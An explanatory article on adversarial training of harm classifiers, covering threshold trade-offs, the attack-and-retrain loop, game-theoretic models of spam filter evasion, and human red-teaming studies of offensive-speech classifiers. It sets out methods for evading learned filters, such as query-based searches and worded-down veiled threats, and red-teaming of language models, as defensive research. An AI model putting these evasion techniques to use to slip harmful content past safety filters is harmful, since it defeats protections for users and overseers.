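# Adversarial training of harm classifiers on the cases they miss

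## What a missed case is and how the search-and-retrain loop works

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and scores it for harmfulness. Online platforms use these models to catch threats and abuse. Email providers were the first to use similar models on a large scale, to filter spam. More recently, AI companies have used harm classifiers with language models, the systems behind chatbots, to block dangerous requests and answers. All of these classifiers make mistakes, and their operators usually worry most about the harmful text that gets through.

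Adversarial training tries to find such mistakes before they do damage. People or programs attack the classifier by looking for harmful texts that it passes as safe, and its developers then retrain it with those texts included and correctly labelled. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harder the next attack becomes, how many harmful texts still get through, and how many harmless texts the retrained classifier blocks by mistake.

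### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The score usually runs from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier treats any text that scores above it as harmful. A false negative, or missed case, is a harmful text that the classifier passes as safe. A false positive is a harmless text that it blocks.

Take an invented messaging service with a classifier for threats. Its users send a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are threats.

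| Threshold | Threats blocked | Threats missed | Harmless messages blocked | Harmless messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 998,000 |
| 0.1 | 980 | 20 | 20,000 | 979,000 |
| 0.01 | 998 | 2 | 200,000 | 799,000 |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 80 more threats and blocks 19,000 more harmless messages, about 240 for each extra threat. Lowering it again to 0.01 catches another 18 threats and blocks 10,000 more harmless messages for each one.

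How much it matters that a filter rejects harmless text depends on the application. A messaging service that blocked a fifth of its users' messages would soon lose users. A filter on a story-writing language model can reject more, because the system can discard a rejected draft and generate another. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter built to keep new physical injuries out of machine-written stories. With the threshold near 0.002, the filter missed two or three of 2,447 injurious texts and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, and human raters still found the surviving stories about as good as unfiltered ones. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that storytelling probably made this easier, since a story can continue in many equally good ways. He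 guessed that the filter couldn't be set as cautiously for a stricter task.

*Red teaming*, a discussion of open problems in testing AI systems, makes a similar argument about software that monitors users for misuse. Such a monitor can acceptably flag a lot of innocent activity if human experts review the flags, or if legitimate researchers can get a licence for the blocked uses.

A low miss rate on its own doesn't show that a classifier is good, because a classifier that blocks everything misses nothing. Retraining counts as an improvement when it reduces misses at the same false positive rate, since moving the threshold is enough to reduce misses if the false positive rate is allowed to rise.

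### Why a random sample rarely turns up a missed case

Reading a random sample of the messages a classifier passes is unlikely to turn up a missed case. Harmful texts are rare to begin with, and a good classifier makes them rarer among the messages it passes by a further factor of fifty or five hundred, depending on the threshold. At the middle threshold in the table, 20 missed threats sit among 979,020 passed messages, or one in about 49,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of those messages at random has roughly four chances in five of finding no missed threats. At the lowest threshold the rate is one in 400,000, and the reviewer will almost certainly find none.

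Coming back with nothing isn't very reassuring either. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worked through a simple model of this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably on *m* independent trials and will face *n* more from the same source. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in the new trials works out to

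*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million is 99%. This calculation starts from a pessimistic assumption, because it gives a failure rate of one half the same weight as a failure rate of one in a million, and anyone who knew the system well would choose a different one. But the length of the deployment relative to the test still matters under other assumptions. A clean test is strong evidence about a deployment much shorter than the test, but real deployments are nearly always much longer.

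Rarity also makes it hard to tell whether retraining has helped. Ziegler and colleagues labelled 100,033 fresh texts to compare four classifiers, and the best had two misses while the worst had three.

Deliberate search avoids the problem by not sampling at random. Instead, an attacker looks for the kinds of text that the classifier seems likely to misjudge. However, the cases found this way can't be used to estimate how often such texts occur in ordinary traffic.

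### The loop, step by step

1. Developers train a baseline classifier on ordinary texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. They often add extra weight to the harmful ones, because there are so few.
2. Attackers write new texts or rewrite old ones, trying to produce something harmful that scores below the threshold. In many set-ups they see the exact score after each attempt, so they can tell whether a change has brought them closer.
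3. People other than the attacker label the finds.
4. Developers retrain the classifier on all the data so far: the ordinary texts, the finds of earlier rounds and the new ones.
5. Attackers start again on the retrained classifier.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round.

For example, suppose an attacker is testing the messaging service's classifier, which has a threshold of 0.1. She starts with "I'm coming to your house tonight and you'll be sorry", which scores 0.96. She then rewrites it without anything that sounds angry: "Nice porch light. Pity it doesn't reach the side door. See you at eleven." This scores 0.04, so the classifier passes it. Two labellers who don't know the score or her intention both call it a threat. The developers add it to the training data with a few hundred other missed cases, and the retrained classifier scores it 0.72.

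The new classifier now catches that attack. In the next round, the same attacker tries "Lovely dog you have. Didn't bark once last night", which scores 0.06, and the developers have a new missed case. A neighbour also writes, "Your side door light is out, I'll come by at eleven and fix it." The new classifier scores this message 0.15, up from 0.02 with the old one, and blocks it.

So a round can fix one error, leave a similar one in place and create an error of the opposite kind. Whether the fix extends to similar errors matters most, because no attacker will write out every veiled threat.

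The loop depends on the third step because attackers have good reason to interpret harm too broadly, especially if they are paid for finds. In the first round run by Ziegler and colleagues, writers could submit a text only if the classifier scored it below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. The labellers marked only 46% of the 1,492 texts from that round's training set as injurious. If the developers had relied on the writers' judgment, more than half of the new examples would have trained the classifier to block texts that other readers thought harmless.

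Automated attackers need the outside label even more, because a program that swaps words until the score drops may also remove the harm. A second model can't supply that label. As Ziegler told Filan, if the developers had another model that could tell whether the text was still harmful, they should have used it as the classifier. Filan disputed a related argument that training a model to attack the classifier was pointless for much the same reason. He said such an attacker could still direct human labellers to the places where the classifier is weak, and their labels would be new information. Ziegler conceded that his team's argument had perhaps been "a little bit overstated". Automated search could therefore still be useful, as long as a trustworthy source labels what it finds.

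If an attacker could try every possible text and the classifier had the capacity to learn every correction, the loop would continue until no missed case remained. In practice, attackers stop when they run out of time or money. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did much to bring this method into the field, illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds to find. The twenty-fifth would then take about a year and the thirtieth about 34 years. Because a deployed classifier goes through far more trials than any tester can run, the fortieth may still turn up in use.

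### Any text at all, or a slightly altered image

The terms "adversarial example" and "adversarial training" came into wide use through research on image recognition, where they have a narrower meaning. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), gave the best-known demonstration. They took a photograph that a model classed as a panda with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern that people could hardly see. The model then classed the picture as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), wrote the defence as a contest between two optimisers:

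min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change to the image and *L* the model's error. The inner part is a search for the change, no larger than *ε*, that raises the error most. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to keep the error low despite that change.

The limit *ε* keeps the added noise invisible, so a noisy panda image still shows a panda and its label *y* stays the same. A computer can therefore generate millions of correctly labeled attacks without human labelers. The limit also gives the defender a bounded region around each image to protect.

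Attackers of a harm classifier may write anything, so the set of possible attacks is the set of all texts. Researchers call these attacks unrestricted adversarial examples. Changing two words can turn a threat into a pleasantry, so an edited text may need a new label. Ziegler and colleagues point out that much of the large literature on small text changes, such as synonym swaps, assumes that the meaning survives. They dropped the restriction to small changes and paid people to label the texts.

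The goals also differ. Image researchers mostly want a model that makes no error of any kind within a small distance of a given picture, and Ziegler told Filan that succeeding in something like half of all cases was typical on their standard tests. A harm classifier must, above almost all else, avoid one kind of error, which is missing harmful text, and must do so on any text. Success rates from the image literature are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a retrained harm classifier will catch harmful text.

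### Retraining the filter and retraining the writer

When a classifier screens a language model's output, developers could retrain either model. Retraining the language model changes what it tends to write, while retraining the classifier changes only what the system releases. Ziegler and colleagues applied adversarial training only to the classifier and left their story generator unchanged. Their system sampled one continuation after another until the classifier accepted one.

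Much of the work called red-teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its failures, targets the language model rather than the harm classifier. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test inputs for another and a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. The search found tens of thousands of failures in the model under test. If the classifier missed a harmful reply, the search recorded no failure, so this kind of method can't reveal what its own classifier misses unless somebody labels the replies independently.

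### Worst cases and high-stakes reliability

Most machine learning aims at good performance on average. Christiano argued in blog posts from 2016 onward that this would not be enough for powerful AI systems, because a single rare mistake might do irreversible damage. The usual reference is his January 2019 essay "Worst-case guarantees". According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he proposed separating two demands, that the system do well on average and that it always behave "acceptably". The second is a much lower bar, which an honest mistake or a refusal to do anything would clear. An adversary searches for inputs on which the system behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the system for that behaviour.

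The same account describes a failure that no such adversary could trigger. A system might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a very large number that nobody has yet factored. Such factors are much easier to recognise than to find, so the input that triggers the failure may one day appear in use but never in testing. Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe a bad situation without constructing it. The loop for harm classifiers doesn't do this and uses only texts that somebody has written or generated.

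Ziegler and colleagues define high-stakes reliability as maintaining ordinary performance while avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. For a filtered language model, ordinary performance is the quality of its output, and a catastrophic failure is a harmful text that the filter passes. The researchers assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when shown one, but that checking every output would cost too much. A team might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training and then face hundreds of millions in use.

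High-stakes reliability is the strictest standard anyone applies to harm classifiers, and many are held to looser ones. One missed spam message is a nuisance, and a platform that misses one insult in fifty may still be doing a decent job. Adversarial training could therefore be useful even if it falls well short of high-stakes reliability.

### Three yardsticks

The most direct measure is the residual failure rate, the share of texts passed in ordinary use that are in fact harmful. If a fraction *h* of incoming texts is harmful, and the classifier misses a fraction *m* of the harmful ones and blocks a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the residual failure rate is

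*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)).

The residual failure rate depends heavily on *h*, which doesn't depend on the classifier. With *m* at 0.1% and *f* at 25%, a stream that is 2% harmful yields one harmful text in about 37,000 passed. If the filter screens a language model's output and a user's story has reached a point where 90% of the drafts are harmful, the rate rises to about one in 84, because the system keeps drawing drafts until one passes and each harmful draft is another chance for a miss. Ziegler told Filan that his team noticed this only after collecting their test data and had to correct their estimate. The rate doesn't account for people who are trying to get past the filter, and estimating it when it is very low requires special statistical methods.

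Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues proposed two substitutes. One is the error on adversarial test sets, meaning the share of deliberately difficult harmful texts that the classifier misses. This figure is informative only for sets that attackers collected against a different classifier, because a set collected against the classifier being tested contains only texts it misses. The figure also doesn't cover texts those attackers didn't think of.

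The other substitute is attacker effort, meaning the time, queries or money an attacker spends to find each missed case. This comes closest to what a defender facing real opponents wants to know, and unlike a fixed test set, it lets the attacker adapt to the retrained classifier. It doesn't measure how harmful the missed cases are or how often similar texts appear in ordinary use, and the results apply only to attackers with similar skill, tools and patience.

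## Mathematical models of an evader facing a learned filter

Researchers began to model how people evade learned filters in the early 2000s, starting with spam filters. In these models, an evader rewords a harmful message so that the filter passes it. The evader has limited resources, some knowledge of the filter and a reason to stop. The models leave out most of what makes language difficult, but their precise assumptions make it easier to see what retraining relies on.

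### The worst-case objective

The objective that image researchers use needs two changes before it fits harmful text. Attackers can make changes of any size, and only harmful texts need a disguise. Developers would then be looking for

min over *θ* of { average over harmful *x* of [ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x′*, harmful) ] + *λ* · average over harmless *x* of *L*(*θ*, *x*, harmless) }.

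As in the image version, *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters and *L* for its error, or loss, which grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The allowed set *A*(*x*) contains the harmful text *x* and every other harmful text that would serve the attacker equally well, and *x′* is the text in that set that the classifier most confidently passes as safe. The second average covers harmless texts, and *λ* sets how much errors on them count.

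According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a guarantee of this kind has to start from an attack model, a precise definition of the attacks to resist. For images, the limit *ε* provides that definition, but nobody can list all the ways to reword a threat, so no program can compute the maximum over *A*(*x*).

The training loop replaces that maximum with the loss on whatever texts the attackers find, which can't exceed the true worst case and may be far below it. Suppose the loss on a harmful text is minus the natural logarithm of its score. One rewording of a threat scores 0.10, for a loss of 2.3, and another scores 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. The attackers find only the first. Retraining raises its score to 0.90 and cuts its loss to 0.1, but if the second rewording still scores 0.01, the worst-case loss is still 4.6. The worst case also depends on *θ*, so it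 may change when the developers retrain, and the texts they trained on were found by attacking the old classifier.

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* uses constraint generation, an exact method similar to the adversarial training loop. A program fits the best filter against a list of attacks, searches for an attack that evades it, adds that attack to the list and fits the filter again. The procedure must end if the number of possible attacks is finite and the search never misses one that works. The loop for harm classifiers follows the same steps, but neither condition is guaranteed.

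Even an exact inner search wouldn't guarantee that training finds the best *θ*. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) proves that its algorithm converges to the robust optimum if the loss is convex in the parameters and concave in the attacker's changes. Roughly, this means that neither side can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Most current harm classifiers are deep neural networks, which don't meet these conditions, and for such networks the paper offers experiments instead of a proof.

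### An evader who pays for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns numerical gains and losses to both sides' choices. A spammer loses something for every change to a message and gains a fixed amount if the message gets through, so a disguise isn't worth making if the losses exceed the gain. The filter's operator gains 1 for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email blocked, depending on the experiment.

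The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, then the standard choice for spam. It weights each word by the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights as if words occurred independently. It blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

If a spam message scores 3.0 above the threshold and the spammer knows some harmless words that each lower the score by 0.8, adding three of them leaves the message 0.6 above the threshold, and a fourth takes it 0.2 below. In the main experiments, a successful evasion added 20 to the spammer's utility and each added word subtracted 1, so adding four words was well worth it. With 20 such words, a spammer could disguise a message that started 16 above the threshold.

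An operator who knows how much effort each change to a message takes the spammer can adjust the filter to account for those changes. For each incoming email, the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly that email. For example, if the spammer would add four harmless words to a plain sales pitch, the probability of the plain pitch counts toward the total for the version with the added words. The filter then compares this total with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote the email, and blocks the email if it is more likely to be spam than not.

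| Kind of message | Legitimate | Spam before the disguise | Spam after the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (3.0 above the threshold) | 10 | 201 | 0 |
| With four harmless words (0.2 below) | 100 | 82 | 283 |

The original filter blocks the plain kind and passes the padded kind, so the disguise raises its misses from 82 to 283. The adjusted filter blocks the padded kind and misses none of this spam. It can also let the plain kind through, since spammers no longer send it. False positives rise from 10 to 100. If the operator considered a blocked legitimate message ten times worse than a missed spam, blocking the padded kind would be as bad as missing 1,000 spam messages. Passing it would miss only 283, so the operator would do better to let it through.

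Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for a blocked legitimate email set at 10, they got these results:

| Spammer's method | Standard filter: spam missed | Standard filter: legitimate blocked | Adjusted filter: spam missed | Adjusted filter: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | 2 | – | – |
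| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swaps up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the standard filter, and adjusting the filter completely reversed this effect. False positives fell, because once spammers stop sending certain messages undisguised, the filter can pass the legitimate emails that resemble them. The adjustment can also make the filter block legitimate emails that resemble disguised spam, but this didn't happen, presumably because few emails among linguists did.

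This test strongly favours the defender, though. The operator knew exactly which changes the spammer could make, what each would cost and what an evasion was worth, so the filter could reverse the disguise almost mechanically. The 93 misses were also counted while the spammer was still attacking the old filter.

### How many test messages an evader needs

The spammer in that model also knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic. Their evader sees only whether the filter blocks or passes each message. She has one spam message that it blocks and one legitimate message that it passes, and she can send as many test messages as she likes. She wants to get her spam through with as few changes as possible, or nearly as few.

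Lowd and Meek proved that an evader can feasibly find a near-minimal disguise by querying any linear filter, meaning one that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. When the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word is present, and every change is equally hard to make, she can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries she needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

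Her method starts from the legitimate message, which she treats as her spam with many changes. She sends versions with one change undone, or with two changes replaced by a single new one, and keeps any version that passes. She stops when no such step works. Her final disguise has at most twice as many changes as the smallest one that would pass. If there were one with fewer than half as many, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message through than some pair of hers, and she could have made that swap. She never has to learn the whole filter. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect a verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all cases.

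If features can take any numerical value and costs are proportional to the size of the change, the evader can get as close to the minimum cost as she likes. She needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

To see what a polynomial number of queries means in practice, Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Against naive Bayes, the median successful run with a list of 23,000 dictionary words took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 queries and changed 34. Over half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. However, 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against another kind of linear filter failed at the outset because the evader couldn't find a single word that changed a verdict.

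The theorem holds for any linear filter, however the developers arrived at the weights, and retraining a linear filter produces another linear filter. Retraining may force the evader to change more words, but the same search still works. The theorem does require the filter to stay fixed while she searches, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what she learns about one version would help against the next. If a search takes 25,000 test messages, frequent updates or a cap on test accounts might protect the filter more than the new training examples do.

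Neural networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes that people's best response to a linear classifier has an exact formula, but for most other classifiers it can change abruptly and is hard to compute. This probably hurts the defender more than the evader, because a defender who wants to train against the best response has to find it, while an evader needs only one disguise that works.

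### Simultaneous and leader-follower play

The evader and the filter's operator each have a best choice that depends on what the other does. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) applies this to an operator and a sender who choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The sender in this model has its own goal, as a spammer wants to sell something, rather than only trying to do as much damage as possible. A filter designed for a purely destructive opponent may therefore be too cautious.

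Their theorem on when such a game has exactly one equilibrium turned out to have a flawed proof, which Christian Kanzow discovered. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, published a corrected version. At least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex, their penalties for extreme choices are strongly convex, and their options form closed, bounded and convex sets. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature, and the penalties must be large enough. In the simplest case this last condition is

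*ρ*(filter) ≥ 1 / *ρ*(sender),

where *ρ*(sender) sets how much the sender pays to alter messages and *ρ*(filter) sets how strongly training keeps the filter's weights small. At a sender's price of 4, the filter's penalty must be at least 0.25. If the price falls to 0.5, it must be at least 2. So the cheaper it is to disguise messages, the less heavily the filter can rely on any one feature.

Uniqueness matters because an operator and a sender who aim for different equilibria may both do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from random starting points to see whether the runs reached the same equilibrium. All of them did when the penalties met the condition or fell short of it by a factor of up to four. At a factor of eight or sixteen, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

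They also measured how much worse a filter performs when it is trained for an evader who doesn't appear. They scored filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is really spam. On one provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 on unaltered messages and 0.912 against the equilibrium sender, while the equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925. In all eight such comparisons, the equilibrium filter did better against the equilibrium sender, but in seven it did worse on unaltered messages.

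Models in which the operator and the sender choose simultaneously often don't fit a public filter, because anyone can send it test messages. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) let the operator move first and the sender see the filter before responding. They point out that the simultaneous solution loses its guarantee if the sender can probe the filter, doesn't play the equilibrium, or faces a game with several equilibria. The leader-follower solution doesn't depend on a unique equilibrium, though it still assumes a sender who minimises a known objective function. It is hard to compute because every candidate filter requires working out the sender's best reply, and even the simplest linear version of such problems is NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer found special cases that standard software can solve, at least to a local optimum.

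In tests on four email collections, the best leader-follower filter beat logistic regression in 57 statistically significant comparisons and lost in 5. Against the simultaneous filter, it won 16 and lost 14. For this mail, at least, anticipating the sender mattered much more than the assumed order of play. Both kinds of filter had their clearest advantage when training data were scarce, and it shrank as the training sets grew.

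### Whether repeated retraining settles or cycles

Retraining has settled when another round changes nothing, because the attackers' best reply to the current classifier is the attack it was already trained against. Harmful texts may still get through. For example, suppose a spammer can add harmless words from either of two lists, and a filter can ignore only one list at a time. If the operator always retrains on the latest spam, the filter ignores list A, the spammer switches to B, the filter ignores B and counts A again, and the spammer goes back to A. A filter that chose which list to ignore at random for each message would stop this cycle, since switching would gain the spammer nothing, but half the spam would still pass.

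If both sides can randomise, a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options always has an equilibrium, and linear programming can find it. *equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, a post that sets out an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, builds on this by proposing to solve the game for a finite sample of cases. The next step would be to try to prove that the solution is nearly optimal for the full game, provided that the class of models isn't too flexible.

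When Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and filter keep taking turns, the filter operator's results alternated between two values and never reached an equilibrium. The spammer padded messages with the most innocent-looking words, which made those words common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and the following filter resumed treating them as signs of legitimate mail. Each round's filter learned only from that round's messages. Adversarial training of harm classifiers keeps the examples found in earlier rounds, which should prevent this cycle, although a filter trained this way permanently loses some of the words that helped it recognise legitimate mail.

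Recent papers differ on whether repeated rounds of attack and retraining converge. *CHASE* (2026) put a language model, rather than a classifier, through three such cycles. On five kinds of attack kept out of training, the average harmfulness score of the model's answers fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115, which the paper interprets as a sign of convergence. Over the same cycles, the trained attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its successes became less useful to it, with their convincingness falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) alternated between training an eavesdropper and training a detector for a method of sharing encryption keys. An analysis over 20 rounds found that the two didn't converge. The paper treats its shorter, five-round runs as only a coarse indication of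 convergence, and *CHASE* ran only three cycles.

Retraining may also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies groups of users, not evaders, that grow or shrink according to how well a repeatedly retrained classifier serves them. With an optimal classifier, several groups can survive at equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance pushes the system away from it.

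### The coverage condition

A set of missed texts is a type if retraining the classifier on a few correctly labelled members would make it catch them all. Retraining then removes the classifier's failures if three conditions hold, each of which can fail independently: the attacks cover every type, the labels are right, and the model can fit the new data while still fitting the old.

Lowd and Meek give an example in which the attacks can't reach every type of missed case. A filter passes exactly two messages and blocks all others. The evader knows one of them, and the other would suit her better. Every other message gets the same verdict, so she can't tell whether she is getting closer, and she can find the second only by luck or by trying everything. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10^15 messages, which would take some 36 years to test at a million per second. Nobody would deploy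 that filter, but a useful one could contain an equally isolated missed case. Such a case is less dangerous because real attackers would also struggle to find it, but they may know something the testers don't, and ordinary users might hit on it by accident.

Training on many kinds of attack doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) analyses training that switches among a fixed pool of attack types. Under strong assumptions about the loss, the training approaches the minimum of a weighted average over the pool, which gives no weight to attacks outside it. A survey, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), also warns that adding adversarial examples to the training data guarantees nothing against new kinds of attack. More rounds of training may not help either if the attacker learns from its own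 successes. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed an attacking language model through 24 iterations of training that rewarded each success. Its attacks became less varied, even when the defending model never changed.

Wrong labels can make retraining counterproductive. If labellers mistake the threat "Nice porch light. See you at eleven" for a friendly note, it enters the training data as harmless, and retraining lowers the scores of similar threats. Dalvi and colleagues ran a repeated game that had a version of this problem. Each new model learned from the previous filter's verdicts, so any spam that filter had missed counted as legitimate mail in the next round.

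Even with complete coverage and perfect labels, the model may be unable to fit the data. Consider a linear filter that scores four messages by adding up word weights:

- "You will be safe" (harmless)
- "You will not be safe" (a threat)
- "You will be sorry" (a threat)
- "You will not be sorry" (harmless)

Suppose adding "not" makes one harmless message harmful and one harmful message harmless. A filter that adds up a weight for each word can't classify all four messages correctly, because "not" would have to raise the score in the first pair and lower it in the second. Each round of retraining therefore fixes one message and breaks another. A model that takes account of how words combine can classify all four correctly, but extra capacity isn't always enough in practice. The injury classifier that Ziegler and colleagues trained was a neural network, and it too failed to fit its adversarial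 data. If a threat and a friendly message are word for word the same, no classifier that sees only the text can block one and pass the other.

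## Experiments in which people write the missed cases

Between 2019 and 2024, several research groups ran the adversarial training loop with people as the attackers. People can use irony, allusion and common knowledge, and they usually know whether what they have written is harmful. But they repeat themselves and disagree about what counts as harmful. The classifiers in these experiments were early neural language models such as BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), so their error rates are out of date by 2026. The comparisons between rounds, and between kinds of training data, are probably less outdated.

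### How much harder the next attack becomes

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues started with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would pass but that wouldn't be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The task was a game in which workers could win up to five points, which weren't worth any money. They had two tries at each point and learned after each try whether the message had passed.

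In each round, people wrote 1,000 messages that the classifier missed. The researchers added 800 of them to the training data and kept the rest for tuning and testing. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest retrained one missed it.

| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that passed both classifiers | Messages that passed the original classifier |
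|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% | 83.2% |

In round 1, workers had to beat only the original classifier. They needed about 1.3 messages to find each missed case in that round, 3.2 in the second and 5.5 in the third. If the number of attempts is a fair measure of attacker effort, retraining twice made a missed case about four times as hard to find.

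The retrained classifiers had become harder to beat. The workers are unlikely to have been getting tired or running out of ideas, because the last column shows that they got past the original classifier slightly more often in the later rounds. That classifier never changed, so it serves as a control.

These rates depend on the workers' own judgment of what was offensive. Dinan and colleagues had two people review every harmless message they used. They report that the missed cases workers submitted were clearly offensive, but they don't describe a similar check on each one. Ziegler and colleagues had other people label the missed cases their workers submitted, and rejected more than half of those from the first round.

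In *Learning from the Worst* (2020, final version 2021), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had 20 trained and supervised writers try to fool a hate speech classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. Over four rounds, the writers produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. They looked for false positives as well as missed cases, and the researchers kept the entries that the classifier judged correctly too.

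| Round | Hateful entries the classifier passed | Harmless entries it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate fell by half, from 54.7% to 27.7%. Misses, however, fell only after the first retraining and then stayed at around a third. All of the later improvement was in false positives. (The paper's running text swaps the two columns, but only the order shown here fits its entry counts.)

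Even the first drop is hard to interpret, because half of the entries from the second round on were edits of other entries. Writers made these edits without seeing the classifier's verdict, and the edits may have been easier to classify than live attacks.

However, the attackers were improving too, so a constant miss rate could hide some progress by the classifiers. Vidgen and colleagues gave the attackers a list of known weak points in round 2 and sent them to real hateful posts for inspiration in round 3. In round 4, each attacker concentrated on one target group. The share of hateful entries that were implicit or subtle rose from 15% in round 2 to 29% in round 4. The classifiers missed 46% of such entries overall, compared with 18% of threats.

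A fixed test set removes this problem. Vidgen and colleagues scored every version on the same entries from round 4, using macro F1, which averages performance on hateful and harmless texts and runs here from 0 to 100. The original classifier and the version retrained on round 1 both scored 60.9. Adding round 2 raised the score to 74.8, but adding round 3 raised it only to 76.0. The last version was at a disadvantage because the round 4 writers were attacking it. Even so, a gain of about one point from nearly 10,000 new entries suggests that returns were diminishing quickly.

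### What the retrained classifier catches, and at what cost

Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who had no classifier to beat, to test whether any extra training data would improve the classifier. In samples of 100, 13% of these ordinary messages contained profanity, while none of the messages that fooled the classifier in the first round did. Negation was more common in the messages that fooled it (23% against 12%), as was figurative language (19% against 11%), and more of them required knowledge of the world to understand. One described people as "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. By the third round, nearly 10% of the messages that fooled the classifier contained the word "not", compared with under 3% of ordinary messages.

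The researchers held back 100 finds from each round for testing. The table shows how many of them each classifier caught.

| Test finds | Original classifier | Plus 2,400 ordinary messages | Plus round 1 | Plus rounds 1–2 | Plus rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0* | 58 | 70 | 81 | 86 |
| Round 2 | 0* | 20 | 0* | 57 | 59 |
| Round 3 | 0* | 8 | 22 | 0* | 50 |

The zeros marked with an asterisk result from how the messages were selected. A message counted as a round 3 find only if the original classifier and the version trained on rounds 1 and 2 had both passed it, so neither could catch any. The rise from 0 to 50 in the last row can't be used to measure improvement, because any change that altered some of a classifier's verdicts on these messages would raise a score that started at zero.

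A fairer comparison is between two classifiers that the round 3 workers weren't attacking. The one trained on 800 finds from round 1 caught 22 of the round 3 finds, and the one trained on 2,400 ordinary messages caught 8. The adversarial data gave considerably better results with a third as many examples, even though the round 3 workers were attacking a direct successor of the classifier trained on it. The exact numbers are uncertain with only 100 test messages, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The final classifier still missed half of the round 3 finds, even though a third of its adversarial training data came from the same pool of workers and the same kind of attack.

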